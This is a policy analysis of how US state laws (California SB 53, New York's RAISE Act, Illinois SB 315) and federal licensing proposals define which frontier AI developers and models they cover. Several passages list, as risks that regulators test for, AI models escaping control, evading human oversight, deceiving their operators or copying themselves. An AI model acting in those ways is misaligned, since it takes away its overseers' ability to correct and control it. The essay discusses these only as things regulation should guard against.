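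Newsom's point about small models is stronger, but it is a reason to cover more developers, and he did not propose a threshold that would do so. He agreed that companies should adopt safety protocols and that California might have to act without Congress. But he wanted more evidence first, so he asked the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment, to report on how the state should proceed.

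### The California Report's four kinds of threshold

The scholars' working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025). The group did not endorse any bill, but it gave legislators a way to compare thresholds by sorting them into four kinds.

Developer-level thresholds depend on characteristics of the company, such as its number of employees. US workplace rules, for example, excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping some injury records. Cost-level thresholds depend on the resources used to develop the model, such as training compute. Model-level thresholds depend on how the finished model performs in tests. US law similarly limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million. Impact-level thresholds depend on how widely people use the model or what they use it for.

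Their default advice was to match the threshold to the law's purpose. A legislature that wants to spare start-ups can exempt small companies. One worried about a particular dangerous ability should look at test results, and one worried about large-scale disruption should look at the model's reach.

Bommasani and colleagues then added three practical considerations:

- **Determination time** is the point at which a company can know that the law covers it. User numbers come only after release, and a law can hardly require careful handling of training data from a company that discovers it is covered a year after launch.
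- **Measurability** is how hard the quantity is to measure and how far people agree on the method.
- **External verifiability** is whether anyone else can check the answer. An earlier AI policy in New York let companies decide for themselves whether they were covered, and many concluded that they were not.

No kind of threshold does well on all three. Outsiders can repeat a capability test, for instance, but only after the model has been trained. The group therefore rejected relying on a single metric and pointed to the EU's Annex XIII, which lets the Commission consider several.

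The group was most sceptical of developer-level thresholds. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a fairly small firm can build an influential model, and OpenAI and Anthropic may also look small by headcount. A size test could also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The group concluded that training compute should not be used alone either, though it could work as an inexpensive first filter. It considered test results and user numbers promising, but nobody had settled which tests to trust, and the developer of an open model may not know how many people use it.

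According to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025), the working group advised that compute may be policymakers' "most attractive option". The working group's report makes a narrower claim, comparing compute only with other measures of cost, such as dataset size.

Finally, the group recommended that officials be able to replace a metric as well as change its value. The Institute for Law & AI had made the same point in comments on the draft, arguing that a law needs some threshold and that any threshold will become obsolete. It also preferred compute, combined with other measures, to tests of company size.

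### The two tiers of SB 53

SB 53 uses training compute to determine which developers it covers and annual revenue to determine how much they must do. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

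| Duty | Frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Respect whistleblower protections for safety staff | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a frontier AI framework, follow it and review it every year | No | Yes |
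| Publish summaries of each new model's catastrophic risk assessments | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Make no materially false or misleading statements about following the framework | No | Yes |
| Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns | No | Yes |

The basic report contains almost nothing about safety. It lists the developer's website and a way to contact the developer, along with the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A company could fit this on one page, and it does not have to publish a report for a model it never releases.

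Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Help that anyone could get from another public source does not count.

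In the framework, a large developer explains how it assesses and reduces such risks, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. The framework must also cover the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model evades human oversight. The developer sends a summary of those internal risks to the Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets. That summary is exempt from the state's public records law.

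Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earns $450 million in 2026 and $600 million in 2027. It is a frontier developer throughout, but it needs a framework only from 1 January 2028, even if its models have not changed. If a company with $10 billion in revenue buys control of the laboratory, the laboratory counts as large immediately, because the revenue test includes affiliates.

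This design answers only half of the working group's objection to judging companies by size. A supermarket chain with billions in revenue has no duties unless it trains a frontier model. However, a small developer with a very dangerous model does not have to publish how it manages the danger. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups made this argument while the legislature was considering the bill, asking for a focus on "model risk, not developer size".

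SB 53 also does little to meet Newsom's objections to SB 1047. It applies from the same number of operations and takes no account of where customers use a model. The legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law. Unlike SB 1047, however, SB 53 does not require a shutdown switch or an outside audit, and it does not itself forbid the release of a dangerous model. Newsom apparently considered the threshold too crude to justify those requirements but acceptable for disclosure.

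### How the bill changed in 2025

The two tiers were a late addition to SB 53, which was mainly a whistleblower bill when the Senate passed it in May 2025. Wiener added the transparency rules in July, after the California Report appeared. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 16 July, describes that version and the amendments Wiener accepted. The committee's analysis for 11 September, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), lists the changes that followed.

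| | Text of 8 July | With the committee's July amendments | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in revenue | Basic duties above 10^26 operations, full duties if revenue also exceeds $500 million |
| Outside audits | None | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Who can change the definitions | Attorney General | Attorney General | Legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
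| Highest penalty | Not specified | $10 million | $1 million |
| Theft of a model's parameters | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable only if it leads to death or injury |
| Model reaches one of the developer's own danger thresholds for the first time | Not reportable | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Published | Published | Summaries sent to the state in confidence |

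The committee proposed the $100 million revenue test in July because the working group had warned against relying on compute alone. Anthropic had recently mentioned the same figure in its proposal for a transparency law. At that stage the bill still had a single threshold, since a company had duties only if it met both the compute test and the revenue test.

Raising the figure to $500 million eased the requirements for only some developers. Those with revenue between $100 million and $500 million went from full duties to basic ones, while those at or below $100 million, which the July amendments would have exempted, gained the basic duties. The committee's September analysis describes the result as a "two-tiered system" that places stricter demands on companies with more resources while keeping a minimum for all frontier developers.

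That minimum may be weak. The committee describes penalties for a large frontier developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework, but mentions no civil penalty for a smaller one. Even for a large developer, a $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a model provider up to 3 per cent.

The new definition of a reportable incident was probably the bigger loss. If an intruder steals a frontier model, the developer does not have to tell California unless somebody is hurt, although the point of reporting a theft is to act before that happens. In the EU, the Commission treats the theft itself as reportable. California developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

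Dropping the audits removed the main outside check on whether companies follow their frameworks. In July, the committee had argued that companies should not assess their own compliance, and had allowed more than four years for a market in AI auditing to develop. In September, it noted that the working group had stressed independent evaluation, which the amended bill no longer required. Anthropic supported the amended bill, praising its use of disclosure in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, still opposed it.

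### "Multiple-tiered thresholds"

The statute also allows for tiers unrelated to revenue. A large developer's framework must cover how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds".

The wording dates from the July amendments. The committee had noticed that Google and OpenAI already described new models by how close they came to the companies' own danger levels. It wanted those levels made public so that outside experts could test a model against them and check what the developer had reported.

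SB 53 as enacted says "may", so a developer can use several levels, as OpenAI does, or only one. The EU's Code of Practice is stricter, since a signatory must always have at least one tier that its model has not reached. The July version of SB 53 was also stricter, since it required a developer to state what it would do on reaching each threshold and to tell the Attorney General the first time a model reached one. Under the enacted text, the developer describes how it applies safeguards based on its assessments, and the state may first learn that a model has reached a higher level from the report that accompanies the model's release.

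The legislature thus left graduated safety levels to the developers but required them to follow whatever they publish. A company can still rewrite its levels, provided it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The requirement to follow published commitments gives a cautious company some reason to promise less, since vague commitments are harder to break.

### Updating the definitions

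Section 22757.14 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether and how to update the definitions that set the law's thresholds: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training or release that the law will cover it, how complicated this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It should aim for definitions that are simple and verifiable and that let companies know early whether they are covered.

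These are almost the same as the working group's three practical considerations. The section omits the group's starting point, that the threshold should match the purpose of the law, but it does specify that "frontier model" should cover models at the frontier and "large frontier developer" should cover companies with ample resources.

The three considerations favour numerical thresholds like those already in the statute over a definition based on dangerous capabilities. The committee expected that the department could still recommend capability criteria, as the statute allows. The department would have to explain why targeting the harm more closely was worth the loss of certainty.

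The department must also consider thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with any federal definition to the extent that this fits the purposes of the California law. If Congress adopts a different compute figure, the department will have to consider following it.

Its recommendations go to the legislature and do not change the law by themselves. In the July version, the Attorney General could have redefined a large developer by regulation, using the same criteria. SB 1047 would have given a similar power to a state board. The final version leaves the decision about who is regulated to elected legislators and protects companies from a sudden expansion of the law. The thresholds will therefore stay at 10^26 operations and $500 million until the legislature passes another bill, however quickly the technology changes.

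## New York, Illinois and the use of revenue, spending and open release as second tests

New York and Illinois have both adopted California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. New York's first law on frontier models used spending on compute, rather than revenue, as its second test. Comparing New York's two versions shows which developers a revenue test exempts from the main duties.

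### New York's two versions

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after negotiating changes, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Lawmakers enacted those changes in March 2026.

The December text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined a frontier model in two ways. The first covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, much as SB 1047 would have done. The second covered any model distilled from one of those, if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. Developers had to price the final training run at average US cloud rates on the day it began. Failed runs and earlier experiments therefore didn't count, and a company that owned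 its chips still had to use the market price.

The duties applied only to "large developers", defined as those that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. Anyone who had trained a model of the first kind had already spent that much. The spending test could exclude only a company whose frontier models were all distilled. At $6 million each, such a company would have needed 17 models to pass the test. The distillation rule therefore mainly extended the law to smaller models from companies it already covered.

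Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) also attributes outside audits, whistleblower protections and a $5 million minimum for a developer's single model to the December law. The text Hochul signed contains none of these. The $5 million minimum comes from the New York State Senate's first print of the bill, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* traces the audits and whistleblower rules to earlier drafts.

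Hochul had opened negotiations by proposing SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors won back a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and secured a new state office to oversee the law. They lost the spending test and a ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

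| | New York, December 2025 | New York, March 2026 | Illinois, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute, or distilled from such a model for more than $5 million | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Who has the full duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on compute for these models | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
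| Who has basic duties only | Nobody | All other frontier developers | All other frontier developers |
| Ban on deploying unreasonably risky models | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Highest penalty, first and later violations | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million, $3 million |

The amendment weakened the law by replacing a single threshold with two coverage tiers. A developer that has spent $150 million on compute but earns $50 million a year drops from the full duties to the basic ones. A developer that passed 10^26 operations while spending less than $100 million goes from no duties to the basic ones. Those basic duties have little force, though, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) imposes civil penalties only on large frontier developers.

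New York went further than California in a few ways. A large developer must file a statement naming its main owners, renew it every two years and pay a share of the new office's costs. The office can consider additional reporting requirements, but the Act gives it no express power to change either threshold.

### What the law no longer covers after dropping distillation

Distillation trains a small model on a larger one's answers, and sometimes also on the probabilities that the larger model assigns to each possible next word, which carry more information than the chosen word alone. New York's December definition required the smaller model to have "similar or equivalent capabilities", so it excluded weak imitations.

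Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million. At that rate, $5 million would have bought about 7 × 10^24 operations, so the December law could have covered a distilled model trained with about a fourteenth of the compute that the general threshold required. Under the amended law, the same model is not a frontier model. The compute count includes later modifications to a preceding model, but a distilled model is a new one, so the compute used to train the larger model probably does not count towards the distilled model's total.

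Suppose a large developer trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, distils it into a smaller one trained with 10^25 operations, and releases only the smaller model. The company needs a framework for the larger model and must tell the state about risks from its internal use. It does not have to publish a report or a risk assessment for the model the public uses. The December law would have required a safety protocol for both models, and the developer's tests would have had to consider whether anyone could use the larger model to create another frontier model in a way that increased the risk.

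The Institute for Law & AI had told California's working group that distillation might justify covering models below a compute threshold. New York addressed this only partly, since an outside company that spent $6 million distilling one model would still not have been covered. Any such rule also depends on identifying the model that supplied the training answers, which can be difficult if the developer used them without permission. But neither problem is a reason to stop covering a developer's distillation of its own models, since the developer knows which model it used.

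### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the third state with a law of this kind and the first to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its requirements for a frontier AI framework and annual audits begin a year later.

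A large frontier developer must hire a competent outside auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor gets access to the unredacted documents, but the developer can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

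The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The auditor must also report on internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. The Act does not require the auditor to decide whether the framework's risk thresholds are strict enough. A developer with lax thresholds could therefore pass, although the audit would make it much harder to promise a safeguard and quietly leave it out.

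The audit widens the gap between the two coverage tiers. A frontier developer with $490 million in revenue has basic duties much like California's. At $510 million, it must also produce the framework and internal-risk summaries that California requires, register every year and undergo an audit. The audit requirement begins at least 90 days after the developer crosses the threshold. Because duties increase so sharply at the threshold, the choice of second test matters more than it did when the upper tier only added disclosures.

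### The case for regulating companies

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), gives the most thorough argument for basing regulation on the developer. It argues that the law should cover the large companies at the frontier, whatever models they build.

Their first reason, which Caputo shares, is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to a model's ability. They point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although its training very probably used fewer than 10^26 operations. Compute is also getting harder to count. A model might keep learning after release, or a company might use a more efficient design discovered by an AI system covered by the law to train an equally capable model below the threshold.

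The state laws partly address this argument by counting reinforcement learning toward the compute total. They still leave out the compute a model uses when it answers, and they would not cover the efficient successor.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's second reason is more persuasive. Some dangers arise from how a company operates and would not appear in a description of any single model. A spy could steal the company's secret training methods, or an employee could sabotage its internal security. A skilled autonomous agent with no knowledge of how to make biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge might be dangerous only in combination. They compare AI developers to banks, whose products can become risky overnight if the company's procedures fail, whereas a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

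Regulating the company also reduces arguments about what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust their models and combine them with other software, so a law that requires a report for each "substantially modified" version leaves them unsure which changes they must report. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it has found, and report separately before a decision likely to bring a large gain in capability.

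Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a threshold based on research spending. It would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They present the figure as an illustration and accept that a legislature might count only compute spending or combine several conditions. Because the test includes planned spending, it can apply before a company has trained or sold anything.

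Ball and Ramakrishnan also discuss hybrids, in which training one large model brings the whole company under the law, as a possible intermediate step. The state laws already resemble this. They cover a developer once it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, but the full duties extend to its governance, internal use of models and security. The argument that duties should follow the company is therefore compatible with a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan differ from the states on whether a company that spends billions on AI should be exempt until one of its models passes 10^26 operations.

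A spending test has its own practical problems. A company that uses the same chips for research and for serving customers must decide how to divide the cost, and outsiders cannot easily check a private company's accounts. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a developer might also split its spending among subsidiaries, but argue that banking and labour law already have ways to treat connected companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few frontier developers. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* addresses part of the accounting problem by counting AI development costs regardless of how a company books them.

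They concede a larger weakness, which is that rules for a handful of rich companies will not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier. They have no good answer for other developers, but suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, which would help regardless of who built the model.

### What revenue measures

One clear advantage of revenue over research spending is that companies already calculate it for tax and accounting, so a developer will usually know on 1 January which tier it is in. But revenue is a weak indicator of danger, as trade groups complained in California. Neil Chilson makes the same objection in *More on SB 53*, a newsletter post from before the final vote in 2025. He sees the exemption for smaller developers as a political compromise and expects legislators to narrow or remove it eventually. Chilson also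 opposed the rest of the bill, but his objection to using revenue does not depend on that.

The usual defence of a revenue test is that small companies cannot afford the paperwork. This is a good reason to exempt them from many laws, but it fits frontier AI poorly, because a company that can spend tens of millions of dollars on one training run can afford to write down how it manages the risks. Funding would be a better measure than sales of what a company can pay. The defence will become stronger as chips get cheaper, because smaller businesses will be able to reach 10^26 operations.

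Chilson also complains that company-wide revenue has nothing to do with AI. About 9,100 US companies, including banks, hospital systems and retailers, had sales above $500 million in 2024. Almost none are affected, because a company must also train a frontier model to be covered, and he agrees that most will license one instead. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that licensing or hosting another company's model does not make a business a frontier developer. The revenue test could still lead a few large companies to buy models from smaller developers with lighter duties instead of building their own.

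Thresholds like this can also affect growth. Chilson cites France, where extra obligations begin at 50 employees, as an example of a threshold distorting how firms grow. That is less likely here, because a frontier developer close to $500 million in revenue would hardly turn away customers to avoid publishing a framework. The cost of audits might still influence when it signs a large contract.

### A laboratory without sales and a bank with one model

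Safe Superintelligence, founded by Ilya Sutskever, is the clearest example of the gap in a revenue test. In August, Globes reported that the company had raised $7 billion and that its first product might be close (*SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, 2026). A month earlier, when Nvidia took a substantial stake, the company had no product and expected to increase its compute tenfold within a year (Dina, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, 2026).

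If such a laboratory trained a model above 10^26 operations without earning any revenue, it would have only the basic duties in all three states. It would not need a framework, regular summaries of internal risks or, in Illinois, an audit. It would not have to publish the basic report until it released the model. Nvidia's revenue would count towards the $500 million threshold only if Nvidia controlled the laboratory or the same owner controlled both.

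This exempts the laboratory from the rules that fit it best. The summaries of internal risks are meant for companies that use their models internally, as a company with no customers does. New York's December law handled this better. It counted a developer's own use of a model as deployment, unless the use was to develop or evaluate models, so the laboratory would have needed safeguards before using its model for other work. Under the amended law, a developer deploys a model only by making it available to someone else.

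A bank with $50 billion in revenue is the opposite case. Suppose the bank and the laboratory each spend $120 million on compute to train one model above 10^26 operations. The laboratory spends $2 billion a year on AI research and the bank spends $200 million.

| Test for the full duties | Laboratory with no sales | Bank with one frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million, with compute above 10^26 (the three states) | Basic duties only | Full duties |
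| Compute cost above $100 million, with compute above 10^26 (New York, December 2025) | Full duties | Full duties |
| AI research spending above $1 billion a year (Ball and Ramakrishnan) | Full duties | No duties |

Full duties for the bank seem reasonable if its model is as capable as the laboratory's. The risk is no lower because AI is a small part of the bank's business, and the bank may have less experience handling a dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan could answer that a bank with a modest research budget is unlikely to be at the frontier and that regulators should spend their limited time elsewhere. That is a fair reason to inspect the bank less often, but a weaker one for exempting it from publishing a framework.

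Only the test New York abandoned imposes the full duties on both companies. But like SB 1047, it would have exempted larger models as chips got cheaper. A legislature could fix this by imposing the full duties on any frontier developer that exceeds either the revenue threshold or a spending threshold. The sponsors had wanted a cost test partly to cover venture-funded laboratories and foreign developers with low revenue, including Chinese ones. This combination would cover those that spent enough.

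### Open release as a second test

A law can also treat developers differently depending on whether they publish a model's weights (its learned parameters). The EU reduces some documentation duties for open models without systemic risk, mainly because publication already provides transparency. Supporters of stricter duties want any checks done before release, since a developer cannot recall published weights.

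SB 1047 put extra pressure on open developers without placing them in a separate category. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the original developer remained responsible for a covered model that someone else had fine-tuned for less than $10 million. A company could limit such changes if it kept the model on its own servers, but not if it published the weights. New York's December law had a similar effect, because it required developers to test whether modification could make a model more dangerous and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

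The current laws in California, New York and Illinois neither exempt open-weight models nor add duties for them. Publishing the weights counts as deployment in New York and Illinois because the definition of deployment includes making a model available for modification or copying. The developer must therefore publish the same report as for a closed model. It must also explain in its framework how it protects "unreleased" weights from theft, though this duty has little effect once anyone can download the weights.

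Chilson worried that SB 53 might make the original developer update its report whenever someone else substantially modified an open model. The wording in New York and Illinois makes this unlikely, because the duty falls on a developer that itself deploys the modified version. It is less clear whether the person who modifies the model becomes a frontier developer. New York's definition refers to the computing power that person has used, which suggests that a small amount of fine-tuning is not enough, even on a very large model. Cooley still advises companies that retrain or materially modify frontier models to check whether they qualify.

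The revenue test also favours some open developers over others. A laboratory that gives its model away may earn too little to reach the upper tier, while a conglomerate that releases an equally capable model has the full duties because revenue from its other businesses counts.

If the laboratory in the earlier example published its model's weights and the bank fine-tuned them with a small amount of compute, probably neither would need a framework. The laboratory would have too little revenue, and the bank would not have trained a frontier model. The laboratory would publish its one-page report, but neither company would have to tell the public how it had assessed the model's catastrophic risks.

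## Proposals to license frontier AI by level of concern

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois allow a frontier developer to release a model once it has published the required documents. Under a licensing law, the developer needs an official's permission first. The difference matters most when a test result is ambiguous. A developer with a reporting duty can send the result to the government and carry on unless the government finds grounds to stop it. If the developer needs a licence, the same result keeps the model off the market, because the developer must show that the model is safe enough.

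*Governing AI R&D* (2025) calls this approach approval regulation. US medical-device law combines it with tiers. According to the AI Now Institute, the rules for software devices range from labelling and registration for the least risky to premarket approval and clinical studies for the riskiest. Between 2023 and 2025, US senators and one advocacy group proposed several AI schemes that borrowed parts of this model.

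| Proposal | Trigger | Levels | Condition for release | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal framework, September 2023 | "Sophisticated" general-purpose models, or models in high-risk uses | One | A licence, which requires testing, risk management, data governance and incident reporting | New independent body |
| Romney-Reed-Moran-King framework, April 2024 | More than 10^26 operations, if the model is general-purpose or meant for biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear work | One for coverage, several kinds of licence | A licence that limits how widely the developer can share the model | Left open |
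| Center for AI Policy's model bill, April 2024 | 10^24 FLOP, then capabilities | Four | Permits, from the third level up | Three-judge panels in a new agency |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, December 2024 | Much as in the April framework, if people in the US can use the model | One | An evaluation and a notice, after which the government can prohibit release | Under Secretary of Commerce |
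| AI Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations | One | Taking part in government tests | Nobody approves the model |

### The Senate proposals

Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, made the earliest of these proposals. Their text, reproduced in AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), gives GPT-4 as an example of a sophisticated model and facial recognition as a high-risk use. It has no compute threshold, so a developer whose model was slightly weaker than GPT-4 could not have known whether it needed a licence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, responded that licensing AI developers would first require defining the key elements.

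The April 2024 framework from Mitt Romney and three other senators borrowed its threshold of 10^26 operations from President Biden's order. *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the full text in AGORA, builds the tiers into the licence. A low-risk model might get a licence for open-source release, and a riskier one a licence for vetted customers or limited public use. A higher tier would have limited who could use the model, whereas in most tiered laws it adds duties.

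Officials could consider only whether the model had enough safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, objected to this limit in its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024). It argued that autonomous systems that people struggle to control could cause a catastrophe even if their users meant well.

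In December, the four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced a bill that dropped the tiers. According to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a developer would have run an evaluation designed by a new review office in the Commerce Department and submitted the results. The evaluation had to measure risk against what a person could do without the model. The Under Secretary in charge could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit release if the developer had not reduced the risks enough.

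The review was optional, and the bill banned the release only of models that the Under Secretary had prohibited. If the office did nothing, the developer could apparently release its model once it had met the other requirements. This was closer to a veto than a licence, because the government had to make the case against release. The Under Secretary could only prohibit a model or allow its release, even if it seemed safe for vetted laboratories but too dangerous to publish, whereas the April framework offered a restricted licence.

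Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), moved further from licensing. The Department of Energy would test models for dangers including loss of control, weaponisation by adversaries and attempts to deceive their operators. Developers would have to provide code, training data and model weights on request. Those that released a model without taking part would pay at least $1 million a day.

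However, a developer that cooperated fully could still release and sell its model, however badly it did in testing. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) nonetheless calls the bill a de facto regulatory scheme and predicts that it will develop into active regulation. The bill's text provides some basis for this view, since it gives the department 360 days to recommend a permanent system, including licensing requirements.

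### Four levels of concern

The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, wanted permits from the start. Its *Model Legislation* (2024) is a complete bill for Congress, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which would create a new agency to run the permit system. In *RTFB*, thezvi goes through the bill section by section and quotes its definitions.

| Level | Systems covered | Duties |
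|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, low concern | At first, those with less than 10^24 FLOP in the final training run | None |
| Tier 2, medium concern | At first, those with at least 10^24 FLOP that do not belong in a higher tier | Register the training plan and test every month |
| Tier 3, high concern | Those with a capability that could pose major security risks, or with capabilities at or very near the frontier | Obtain separate permits for hardware, training, weights and deployment |
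| Extremely high concern | The agency would decide within 12 months | The agency would set deployment requirements within 30 months |

Compute separates only the bottom two levels. The 10^24 figure is a hundredth of the threshold in the Senate proposals, and thezvi considered it too low, though crossing it brought fairly light duties. The higher levels depend on what a system can do, much like the graduated safety levels that Anthropic and OpenAI had already adopted. As thezvi notes, the bill also left the highest level for later, as the companies had. But under the bill, a government agency would have decided whether a developer's safeguards were good enough for its level.

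### One model's path through the levels

A general-purpose model that a laboratory plans to train with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the estimated compute behind GPT-4, would start in Tier 2. In early 2024, this was too much compute for Tier 1 but probably not enough to put a model near the frontier. The laboratory would have to register who will train the model, where, for what purpose and the maximum compute they will use. It would also have to supply benchmark scores, even though the model does not exist yet.

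The laboratory tests the unfinished model every month. Suppose its best benchmark score is 61 per cent after one month, 74 after two and 83 after three. A score of 80 per cent on any of the listed benchmarks moves a model into Tier 3, so after the third month the laboratory must stop training and report to the agency.

It now needs a hardware permit for its particular cluster, a training permit to continue, a permit to possess the model's weights and, eventually, a deployment permit. A randomly selected panel of three officials, helped by private technical evaluators, has 60 days to consider an application. The panel can approve or refuse it, attach conditions, or ask for changes.

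The panel scores each application against a rubric. For training, the rubric covers the model's maximum intended capabilities, the developer's explanation of why they are safe, its theory of how they will develop, and its plan for halting training if the forecast proves wrong. This puts the burden of proof on the developer. If it cannot predict what its model will learn, its application scores lower, even if no test has found anything dangerous.

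The panel might let training resume with a limit on compute and an outside audit. Once the model is finished, the laboratory could apply to release it to, say, 200 hospitals. It would have to apply again to offer the model to the public, because a deployment permit covers one version of the model and a specific set of users. It would also need a new permit to add a feature that the original training permit did not mention. thezvi could not tell whether "feature" meant only new abilities or also something as minor as a new button.

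If the model later reached the extremely high level, the bill required the agency to consider whether the model had mathematical proofs of its alignment (that its goals match what people intend) and whether it was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction or copy itself. thezvi expected any system dangerous enough for this level to fail, which would make the level a ban until safety methods improved. The timetable also allowed a gap of up to 18 months between the agency defining the level and settling the deployment requirements.

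Moving a model to a lower tier would be harder. A model that was in Tier 3 only because it was near the frontier could leave as competitors overtook it, but one with a dangerous capability would stay. The bill would require the agency to review its high-concern thresholds every year and correct any that were inadequate, but thezvi points out that it would not require the agency to drop unnecessary ones. Courts could set aside a stricter definition only on clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority.

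Developers of self-driving cars, weather forecasting systems and other specialised products could have used a fast-track form of less than two pages. The list of eligible products included image generators, and thezvi doubted that a product's purpose reliably indicated its underlying abilities.

Open-weight models would have been much harder to license. The bill required panels to weigh the benefits of open release and make no automatic decisions. But the deployment rubric called for plans to trace the model, control later changes and shut it down if necessary, which no open-weight developer could offer. thezvi, who supports such limits, concludes that any serious reading of the rubric would rule out open weights in Tier 3.

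### The argument over licensing

Licensing appeals mainly because the government can refuse a licence, whereas SB 53 relies on disclosure. Sorting systems by level of concern limits the power to refuse to those that seem to warrant it. Under the Center's bill, Tier 1 developers had no duties, and Tier 2 developers needed no permission unless their test scores rose too far.

thezvi adds that fixed technical requirements are too easy to game. A company determined to avoid the purpose of a rule will usually find a way to satisfy its wording, so officials need room to judge whether an applicant is acting responsibly.

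The same discretion creates a risk of favouritism. The Center's bill let panels consider an applicant's resources and reputation, which favours established laboratories over new ones with equally good safety plans. thezvi, who broadly supports the bill, worries that a government could lock out newcomers or deny a permit to someone it disliked. Under the bill, senior officials could not own AI shares or have worked at a frontier laboratory in the previous three years. This would reduce conflicts of interest but exclude many of the people best able to judge an application. Replacing some of the scores with clear requirements, as thezvi proposes, would probably help newcomers more than these restrictions.

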